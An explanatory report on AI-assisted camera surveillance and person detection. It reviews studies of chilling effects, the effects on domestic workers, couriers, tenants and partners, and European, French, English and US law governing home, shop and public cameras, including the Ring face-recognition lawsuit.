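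Stanley disagrees with those who see no privacy problem when only a computer is watching, arguing that people fear the consequences of being watched more than the watching itself. They speak freely to a doctor because they trust that it won't hurt them later, and they will fear a computer if it can have a guard sent after them. This argument is convincing for a camera that alerts the police, but much weaker for one that counts visitors and discards the pictures, provided that people know this and believe it.

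Chilling effects are hard to measure because they consist of things people don't do. According to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, the legal theorist Frederick Schauer wrote in 1978 that the behavioural assumptions behind the idea were "most likely unprovable". Researchers have since tested parts of the idea.

Jansen, Giebels and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of the Presentation of Camera Surveillance on Cheating*, paid 86 Dutch students for each number puzzle they solved. The researchers left each student alone with the answer sheet and filmed secretly to see who cheated. They randomly assigned the students to groups that were led to believe different things about the camera.

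| What students believed | Cheated |
|---|---|
| No camera in the room | 7 of 21 |
| An independent party would check the recording for punishable behaviour | 0 of 20 |
| Researchers would use the recording in an unrelated study of body language | 3 of 22 |
| A computer would analyse their eye movements live and save no video; they also saw themselves on a monitor | 0 of 23 |

The second and fourth groups cheated significantly less than the group without a camera, but the third group's result could be due to chance. Only twenty students were under the authority's camera, so the true cheating rate there could still be as high as 14%. The cameras had no significant effect on whether students cleared away their cup, helped pick up dropped pens or gave money to charity.

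The fourth group's situation was the closest to being filmed by a camera with local processing. These students believed that software would analyse the picture and that nobody would keep it, and none of them cheated. But they were also looking at their own image, and earlier studies had found that this reduced littering, so the experiment can't show how much the automatic analysis affected their behaviour.

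Being on camera can also affect perception. In *Big brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) showed students a face in one eye, hid it with a flickering pattern in the other, and timed how soon they noticed the face. Students who had seen a live video feed of the test booth, and then sat in it facing several cameras, noticed faces looking at them after 2.87 seconds on average, compared with 3.65 seconds for the other students. This is a large difference, at 1.1 standard deviations. The cameras made no difference in a follow-up with striped patterns instead of faces, so a general wish to perform well doesn't explain the result.

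This study deserves some caution. It had only 54 participants before exclusions. Seymour and colleagues say they excluded people who scored above 39 for general anxiety, yet they report an average of 47.9 in both groups, so at least one of these statements must be wrong. Noticing a face sooner is also very different from staying away from a demonstration. Most of the watched students said the feeling of being watched was mild, and their anxiety did not rise.

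Other experiments have found no effect. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* reports a test in which 355 people could share money with somebody else. They gave no more when they were shown pictures of eyes or when others could actually observe them. Observation may discourage bad behaviour more than it encourages good behaviour, which would also fit the results of Jansen and colleagues.

The best experiment on how surveillance affects lawful behaviour concerns internet use. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues contacted 827 Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks. Each time, they randomly decided whether to give each participant an account of how companies and governments track people online. After reading one, participants felt less comfortable than usual searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details. But participants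 who received more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who received fewer, which suggests that the effect is small or soon passes. The study measured how people felt, and they may not have acted on those feelings.

Festic and colleagues list earlier studies with mixed results. Views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell significantly after the June 2013 disclosures about US internet surveillance. But in a survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, the national security law had no direct effect on political expression.

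People singled out by a government describe much stronger effects. A United Nations study collected testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. They reported censoring themselves, staying away from gatherings and avoiding certain contacts. All of them had been targets of digital surveillance, so their accounts show how serious the effect can be but not how common it is.

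None of these experiments compared an ordinary camera with one that analyses its video. The Medellín cameras deterred crime without extra staff to watch them, so the sight of a camera may matter more than how its video is monitored. If so, adding a detector that nobody knows about would do little to change behaviour until its alerts began to have consequences.

### Consent and the right to protect a home

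The argument from consent is that observing someone continuously requires their agreement, and people who pass a camera or visit a place that has one have no real chance to give or refuse it. For example, a courier who objects to a doorbell camera still has to walk up to the door to do the job.

Help Net Security's *Connected homes* reports that researchers at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics examined the privacy policies of twenty camera and doorbell companies. They found that the companies talk about privacy but rarely protect people who never agreed to be recorded.

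The first premise is the weak point. Nobody asks a caller's permission before looking through a spyhole, and few people would want a burglar to be able to refuse being watched. Householders have a right to protect their homes, and a camera that reports a person on the path does roughly what a watchful occupant could do.

The right to protect a home justifies a good deal of monitoring, but only as much as protection requires. It clearly covers an alert about someone at the door, but not a year's record of when the family opposite comes and goes. A camera can also collect far more than an occupant watching from the window, who sleeps, goes out and forgets. Masking the neighbour's property and storing footage only briefly would reduce security very little, so an owner who refuses to do either can't rely on the right to protect a home.

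### New uses for existing cameras

Once somebody has paid for a camera and its installation, each further use costs little. Whoever controls the camera will sooner or later have a problem that it might help solve. Critics conclude that the public should judge a system by its possible later uses as well as its first.

France has loosened its limits on public security cameras since parliament authorised them in 1995. The original law listed the purposes for which authorities could install cameras, and that list has since grown to eleven, according to the CNCDH. A 2022 law on cameras carried by drones and helicopters added the security of public gatherings and border surveillance. In 2021 parliament also allowed local government staff outside the municipal police to view the footage. The changes at Willesden Green station and in Ring's products followed the same pattern.

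A defender can answer that wider use is not necessarily worse. The French parliament made the changes openly, and one of the permitted purposes is managing traffic. The trial programme has not led to face recognition so far.

That answer works for a public authority that has to ask parliament first, but a householder can change a setting without asking anyone, and a software update can add functions to a camera already on the wall. The history therefore supports setting limits before installation, in the hardware where possible, though it doesn't show that every detector will become a face recogniser.

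The research behind the cameras may also be used for surveillance. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which reproduces a press release from *Nature*, describes a 2025 study in the journal by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. The researchers add that papers often call people "objects", which can hide what the work might be used for.

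Jathan Sadowski agreed with these conclusions in a commentary in the same journal, but there are reasons to read them cautiously. The sampling error is below ten percentage points either way, so a large majority of this work does concern people. But extracting data about people covers much more than spying on them, since a car that brakes for pedestrians does it too. A patent also doesn't prove that anyone built the product, and a fivefold rise in the number of papers is hard to interpret without knowing how much the conference grew. "Object" is often just the technical term for anything a detector can find. The study is good evidence that research on finding people feeds into surveillance technology, but weaker evidence of what researchers intend.

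### Workers, tenants, neighbours and partners

Person detection can't be defended as anonymous when the person receiving the alerts knows who uses the room. An employer who gets an alert from the nursery, for example, knows who is in it.

*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies. All of them were concerned about cameras in their employers' homes. One live-in nanny had worked in a house with a camera in her bedroom. She saw a colleague slapped after their employer watched the colleague use a phone on camera and demanded to inspect it. When the employer asked for the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once.

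The workers thought automatic analysis made matters worse. Some feared that employers would use alerts to rate them, for instance by checking how fast they responded when the camera detected a baby crying. One described a camera that turned towards her while she was holding the child. "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself," she said. This fits the critics' definition of a chilling effect, because holding a baby or taking a break is lawful.

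Consent meant little for several workers because those who were migrants feared losing their job, visa or future placements if they objected. Contracts also referred vaguely to "CCTV" without specifying what the software could detect or how long the employer kept the data.

Many of the same workers also saw advantages, since video could show that they had done their job well or settle a disagreement with a child about what had happened. One, who worked for a government official in a house with more than twenty cameras, felt "100% secure". The study by He and colleagues can't show how common these experiences are, because they recruited participants through Facebook groups and university mailing lists and did not interview employers or inspect any devices.

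American research suggests that workers care more about a device's purpose than its technology. *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* reports interviews with 25 nannies and 16 parents who employed nannies. Most of the nannies were comfortable with smart speakers and televisions, which parents had not bought to watch them. They were less comfortable with indoor cameras, because parents often used these to watch the nanny.

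Delivery drivers are similarly watched by people who don't employ them. Nguyen and Zelickson point out in *At the Digital Doorstep* that a porch is both private property and the driver's workplace. Doorbell cameras let customers supervise the work done there. Nguyen and Zelickson interviewed camera owners and Amazon workers and call this supervision "boss behavior", according to Popular Science's *Ring camera surveillance puts new pressure on Amazon gig workers*. If a driver makes 150 stops a day and one door in five has a camera, 30 customers can check that day's work and complain about it.

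Customers do have legitimate complaints. One domestic worker interviewed by He and colleagues had used video from home to show that a delivery company had left a cardboard parcel in heavy rain. That is fair evidence, but a driver mocked in a posted clip has no comparable way to respond.

Neighbours are harder to study because researchers usually find the owners first. Tan, Wong and colleagues interviewed 14 owners of home cameras about how they used the cameras and about tensions with other people, but researchers would need to interview neighbours separately to learn their side. A neighbour has less to fear from the owner than a nanny does, because the owner can't dismiss a neighbour. But neighbours may have to pass the camera on every trip for years, whereas a nanny can leave at the end of the day.

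Good evidence about tenants is also scarce, but it is easy to see how a detector could intrude on their privacy. Suppose a landlord puts a person detector in the hall of a house with three flats to deter thieves. Its log records two people entering late each evening and leaving each morning, although only one of the tenants is usually home at night. The landlord can ask who the second person is and whether the lease allows overnight guests. The tenants can't avoid the hall, and if they complain, the landlord may not renew their lease. A detector that covered only the door of the landlord's storeroom, and ran only while it was locked, would protect against theft without recording when tenants and their guests come and go.

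Within a family, the danger comes from whoever controls the account. One worker in a study by He and colleagues said her father was the only person who could manage, delete or share the recordings at home. Men were in charge of the devices in many of the households studied. In a violent relationship, an alert each time someone leaves the house lets an abuser monitor a partner all day without watching any video. Research by Stephenson and others, cited in the study, found that victims struggle to detect and stop such abuse because the devices are opaque, several people share them, and legal and practical support is weak.

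A camera can also protect a victim, for example by recording an ex-partner who comes to the door in breach of a court order. The same device can be useful or dangerous depending on who holds the password, which makes simple technical remedies difficult. Giving every adult in the home equal access would help an adult daughter whose father controls the camera, but it would also let an abusive partner watch through a camera that the victim had installed for protection.

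## What does the law require of those who run these cameras?

In Europe, the duties depend mainly on where the camera points, who runs it and whether its software recognises individuals. A householder who films only a private garden has almost no duties. A French town generally needs a specific law before its street cameras can send live alerts, even from software that detects people without identifying them. In the United States, filming what anyone could see from the street is mostly lawful, but some states regulate faceprints strictly.

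### A camera that covers only the owner's home

The GDPR does not apply to a private person's "purely personal or household activity". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, reads this household exemption narrowly. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) give the example of a fenced garden that only the owner and their family regularly enter. Recording it is exempt as long as the picture includes no public space or neighbouring property.

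The exemption may not cover cameras inside the home. The EDPB considers whether the owner has a personal relationship with the people filmed, whether the amount of filming suggests a professional activity, and how badly the filming could affect those people. No single factor is decisive. Parents who film a nanny all day are her employers and could dismiss her over what they see, so they can't safely rely on the exemption.

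Publishing a video on the open internet also falls outside the exemption. A householder who publicly posts a clip of a delivery driver therefore needs a legal basis for doing so, even if the camera filmed only the porch.

### A camera that also covers the street

The leading case concerns František Ryneš, a Czech householder. Unknown people had attacked his home for several years, so in October 2007 he fixed a camera under the eaves that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. It recorded in a loop on a hard disk, and only he had access. Within two days somebody broke a window with a catapult, and the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful, and the office fined Ryneš.

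The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2014 that the household exemption did not cover Ryneš's camera. The court reasoned that a camera covering "even partially, a public space" points outwards from the owner's private setting (judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*). The case concerned the GDPR's predecessor, but the EDPB applies the ruling to the GDPR as well. The ruling did not make such cameras illegal. According to the court's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), national courts can take into account an owner's legitimate interest in protecting property, health and life.

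The ruling applies less clearly to a detector that stores no pictures. The court's formal answer describes a system that records people on a hard disk, so the owner of a camera that discards every frame could argue that the ruling doesn't cover it. But the GDPR counts collecting personal data as processing, and a camera without storage still points outwards. A cautious owner would assume that the GDPR applies.

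The owner then needs a legal basis. Consent rarely works, because the camera films everyone who walks past. The usual basis is legitimate interest, which the EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) breaks down into three questions:

1. Is the interest real? The owner needs a present reason, such as earlier thefts at the property or nearby. National crime statistics are not enough.
2. Is the camera necessary? It isn't if a lock, a fence or better lighting would do. The need to film normally ends at the property boundary, and an owner who has to go beyond it should consider masking whatever is irrelevant.
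3. Do the rights of the people filmed outweigh the interest? This depends on the size of the area, the number of people and what they can reasonably expect there. A warning sign does not change what they can reasonably expect.

A person detector can help with the second question because it lets the camera save a few short clips instead of the whole day's footage. It helps less with the third, because those clips show the people whose rights are at stake.

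### A doorbell dispute in Oxfordshire

Judge Clarke (2021), in *Fairhurst v Woodard*, applied the same test in England, which kept the GDPR's rules in its own law after Brexit. Jon Woodard, an audio-visual technician, had put several cameras around his terraced house. His neighbour Mary Fairhurst sued him for harassment, nuisance and breach of data protection law. The judge treated the devices differently:

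| Device | What it filmed | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring doorbell | His front step and the pavement | Justified | Unlawful |
| Driveway camera on another neighbour's wall | A shared driveway, Fairhurst's side gate, part of her garden and her parking spaces | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Shed camera | The car park, often well beyond his own spaces | Unfair, because he misled her about its view | Unlawful |

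The doorbell filmed Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past, and Clarke decided that Woodard's interest in protecting his home outweighed that intrusion. The driveway camera didn't film his house, his shed or his cars. A camera aimed closely at his own parking spaces would have protected them with less intrusion.

Sound was the bigger problem. When a witness tested a similar doorbell, it reliably picked up speech from 68 feet (21 metres) away, but movement reliably triggered it only within 17 feet (5 metres). People could be overheard without knowing the device was there. Clarke concluded that Woodard could have prevented crime without sound, or with a much shorter-range microphone. Owners of these devices could not switch off the sound until a software update in 2020.

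Fairhurst also won her harassment claim, but that depended on Woodard's conduct as well as his cameras, including his false claim that he had sent her picture to the police. Her nuisance claim over the loss of privacy failed because an appeal court had ruled that merely overlooking a neighbour's property was not a nuisance. The UK Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2023 and accepted that visual intrusion can be a nuisance, so a similar claim might do better today. Clarke left the amount of damages for a later hearing.

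Saunders Law's *GDPR vs Ring Doorbells* points out that, as a county court decision, the case does not bind other courts. It is also a poor guide to how an open and cooperative camera owner would fare, because Woodard was dishonest. The word "incidentally" may fit a camera with person detection less well. If the owner gets an alert and a searchable entry every time the neighbour walks past, a court could see that as monitoring her.

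### Shops and workplaces

A business cannot use the household exemption. It has to write down the purpose of each camera, and "for your safety" is too vague. "Preventing theft in the warehouse" is specific enough, according to the EDPB.

The EDPB recommends giving notice in two layers. A sign at about eye level, readable before people enter the monitored area, should state who operates the camera, its purpose and people's rights, along with anything that might surprise them, such as how long the business keeps the video or whether it sends the video outside the EU. If the sign mentions neither recording nor transmission, visitors are entitled to assume that somebody is only watching live. A full information sheet, available at the till for example, should provide the remaining information.

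The owner of a small shop normally notices vandalism the same day, so the EDPB considers 24 hours of storage sufficient, with more time for weekends and holidays. Most other operators should delete video after a few days, and they need a stronger justification to keep it beyond 72 hours. Woodard's clips stayed on Amazon's servers for 30 days.

Anyone filmed can ask for a copy of the video, and the operator has to obscure other people before handing it over. The person asking should say roughly when they were there, for example to within about an hour in a shopping centre with 30,000 visitors a day. If the system has already deleted the video, the operator only has to tell them so. An operator may also reply that it can't find the person in a large amount of unsearchable video, but this is harder to justify if the system uses person detection, which lists the times when somebody was present.

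Employers have less freedom than shopkeepers to use these cameras. Employees can seldom refuse freely, so their consent is usually not valid, and in most cases they don't expect their employer to film them. Cameras are not allowed in toilets. If an employer installs a detector against burglars and then uses its log to check when staff arrive, it needs to justify that new purpose separately. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of a place open to the public requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them.

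Much stricter rules apply once software processes biometric data to single out an individual. A plain person detector doesn't do this, and neither does software that only sorts customers by apparent age or sex. The stricter rules do cover re-identification, where software uses physical characteristics to recognise a returning customer, even if it never learns the customer's name. Matching people by coat colour alone is harder to classify, since a coat is not a physical characteristic of its wearer.

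Private operators usually need explicit consent for facial recognition from everyone whose face the camera analyses. The EDPB gives the example of a hotel whose system recognises VIP guests who have agreed to it. The system is unlawful unless all the other guests have agreed too, because it analyses their faces as well. A doorbell that recognises the owner's friends has the same problem wherever the GDPR applies to it.

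A camera system can fall outside the biometric rules and still be unlawful. French tobacconists have tried cameras that estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy tobacco. *“Augmented” cameras in tobacco shops* (2025), from the French anti-smoking organisation Génération sans tabac, describes serious questions about their legality and customers' rights. The shop has to show that it needs the camera when an assistant could ask for an identity card.

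### Public authorities and the French position

Public authorities carrying out their official tasks need a basis in law and cannot rely on legitimate interest. Police work comes under a separate EU directive.

*Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), by France's data protection authority, CNIL, covers cameras with automatic analysis in streets and some other places open to the public. According to CNIL, only an act of parliament can authorise the most intrusive uses, especially those for policing. For example, a town may not run software on its street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish unless a law allows it.

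For other uses, the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest or a public task, but these cameras analyse everyone in view. To exclude people who have objected, the software would first have to recognise them, which would be more intrusive than detecting them. Unless the operator can offer a workable way to object, CNIL requires at least a formal regulation that sets the right aside and provides safeguards.

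The main exception is for statistics. A metro operator may count passengers to show travellers which carriages are emptiest, as long as the results are anonymous totals and the system keeps no pictures. The operator may not use the software to trigger an immediate response, such as sending a guard to the platform.

In December 2024, CNIL (2024) confirmed that live analysis in public places was forbidden in principle except under the Olympics law. Criminal investigators may run analysis software on recorded video under certain conditions. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes live analysis of footage from public cameras as allowed only on an experimental basis.

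The city of Nice tested this position in court. It wanted to use software to detect vehicles stopping outside schools and alert the municipal police. CNIL concluded in May 2025 that the law did not permit this, and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, agreed on 30 January 2026. The court held in *Nice* that the law allows towns to film public places but does not authorise software to analyse the pictures systematically and automatically. A system can therefore be unlawful in France even if it only detects vehicles and identifies nobody. The RIPOST law has since widened the experimental exception, but a town still needs another law to authorise any use outside it.

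Nice also argued that its system was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The court answered that this could not make up for the missing French law, according to *France Tightens the Legal Framework for Algorithmic Video Surveillance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DDG.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Detecting that somebody is at the gate involves no such comparison, so person detection alone is neither banned nor high-risk.

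| Use | Treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting or counting people | No special category in itself | – |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Banned, with narrow exceptions | February 2025 |
| Inferring the emotions of staff or pupils | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Building a face database by indiscriminately scraping CCTV or the internet | Banned | February 2025 |
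| Other remote biometric identification | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Inferring emotions elsewhere | High-risk | December 2027 |
| Monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour | High-risk | December 2027 |

The exceptions for the police include searching for abduction victims, preventing an imminent threat to life and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. These exceptions require a national law and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

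The makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. With remote biometric identification, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

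The categories depend on what a system is used for, so an ordinary detector can move into a stricter one. If an employer uses it to record how long each worker spends at a bench and rates them on that basis, it is probably high-risk even without face recognition. Software counts as emotion recognition under the Act if it infers from a frown that a person is angry, but not if it only reports the frown.

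People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under the Act as users. The Act therefore largely exempts a householder with a face-recognising doorbell, though it may still cover the doorbell's maker.

### Filming and faceprints in the United States

Under American privacy law, whether someone may be filmed depends mostly on whether they could reasonably expect privacy where they are. Any passer-by can see a person on a pavement or a porch, so recording them is generally lawful. Filming through a bedroom window may be unlawful because people expect privacy there. Wiretapping laws can also forbid recording a conversation if no participant has consented.

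A faceprint reveals more than a passer-by could see. It lets software recognise the same person elsewhere years later, and people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. There is no general federal law on biometric data, as Legal Examiner's *Privacy Rights Lawsuits Target AI Facial Recognition in Ring, Nest Doorbell Cameras* notes, so protection depends on the state. Illinois and Texas have two of the best-known laws:

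| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies and private individuals | Anyone capturing biometric identifiers for a commercial purpose |
| Before capture | Written notice and written consent | Notice and consent |
| Who can sue | The person affected | Only the state's attorney general |
| Sum at stake | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 for intentional or reckless violations | Up to $25,000 per violation |

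The Illinois law is especially expensive for companies because it lets people sue, and thousands can bring a claim together. Under a 2024 amendment, each person can recover damages only once for repeated scans by the same company.

In May 2025 the Texas attorney general secured Google's agreement to pay the state $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. The attorney general alleged that Google had captured faceprints and voiceprints without consent through products including Google Photos and the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera. Google did not admit wrongdoing. The sum covers all the claims together, so it doesn't show how much the faceprint claims alone were worth.

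### The lawsuits over Ring and Nest

On 1 June 2026 Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in a federal court in Washington state. He alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature collected his faceprint without his consent when he visited friends and relatives, and that Ring still has it (Hecht Partners, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc. and Ring LLC*, 2026). He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face the feature has processed, with a separate group for Virginia.

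Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* lists the legal claims: violations of Virginia's consumer protection, appropriation and computer crime laws, intrusion upon seclusion, negligence and unjust enrichment. The appropriation law forbids using someone's name or picture for trade without written consent. Sigwalt also argues that Ring can follow biometric laws when it wants to, since it does not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas.

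In its defence, Ring says that owners choose to turn the feature on, that face data is encrypted, and that every profile is deleted after 180 days without recognition, or sooner if it has no name. The complaint disputes the deletion periods. But the central problem for Ring is that visitors don't choose whether the feature is on. In Britain, Amazon leaves it to owners to get visitors' explicit consent where the law requires it, and prompts them to do so.

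Amazon, however, has strong legal arguments. Only the attorney general can enforce Virginia's data privacy law, on which part of the complaint relies, and the law's definition of biometric data excludes data generated from video recordings. The state's supreme court has also indicated that people cannot sue there for intrusion upon seclusion. The complaint values a person's face data at $20 to $134, citing websites of companies that sell identity checks, which is weak evidence of a financial loss. Sigwalt's claims would be much stronger under a law like Illinois's.

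No one has yet tested the complaint's allegations with evidence. A judge must first decide whether the claims are legally valid and whether Sigwalt can represent millions of other people.

Legal Examiner, a legal-marketing site, reports similar lawsuits over Nest cameras, alleging that Google collects and stores faceprints without consent. It names no case and reports neither Google's defence nor any ruling. Newer Nest models keep face data on the camera, and for those Google might argue that the camera's owner holds the data. Courts may have to decide whether the householder, the manufacturer or the cloud provider is responsible for getting consent.

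### One Raspberry Pi above a shared path

Suppose three households share a path. After two parcel thefts, one resident mounts a Raspberry Pi camera above her door. It detects people, saves short clips and sends her alerts. Its view covers her doorstep, six metres of the path and a neighbour's gate.

In the EU, a resident whose doorstep camera films a shared path should assume that the GDPR's household exemption doesn't apply. Past thefts give her a real interest in filming, which she should document with dates. She should tilt the camera towards her doorstep, mask the gate in the image and not use a microphone. A sign at the start of the path should give her name, the purpose of the filming and how long she keeps the clips. She should keep them for no more than about three days and set a deletion date for the alert log too.

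If a neighbour asks for the clips from Tuesday between six and seven, the camera's owner has to provide any that still exist and show the neighbour, with other people blurred. If the neighbour objects to being filmed, the owner has to stop filming them unless there are compelling grounds to continue. The detector can't be set to ignore one particular person, so in practice the owner may have to narrow the camera's view to exclude the part of the path the neighbour uses. National rules can be stricter. France, for example, generally allows private individuals to film only their own property.

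In England, *Fairhurst v Woodard* suggests that a resident could defend filming her doorstep and people who happen to pass it, but not filming a neighbour's gate or using a microphone that picks up conversations along the path outside her home. In most of the United States, she could film the whole path, though a lease or homeowners' association rules might forbid it.

Adding face recognition would change her legal position most. In the EU she would need explicit consent from everyone who uses the path, including couriers, which would be practically impossible to get. In Illinois she would need written consent from each of them, even though she is a private individual. In Texas the law would probably not apply to her, because she has no commercial purpose, but it could apply to a landlord who installed the same camera to manage the three homes.
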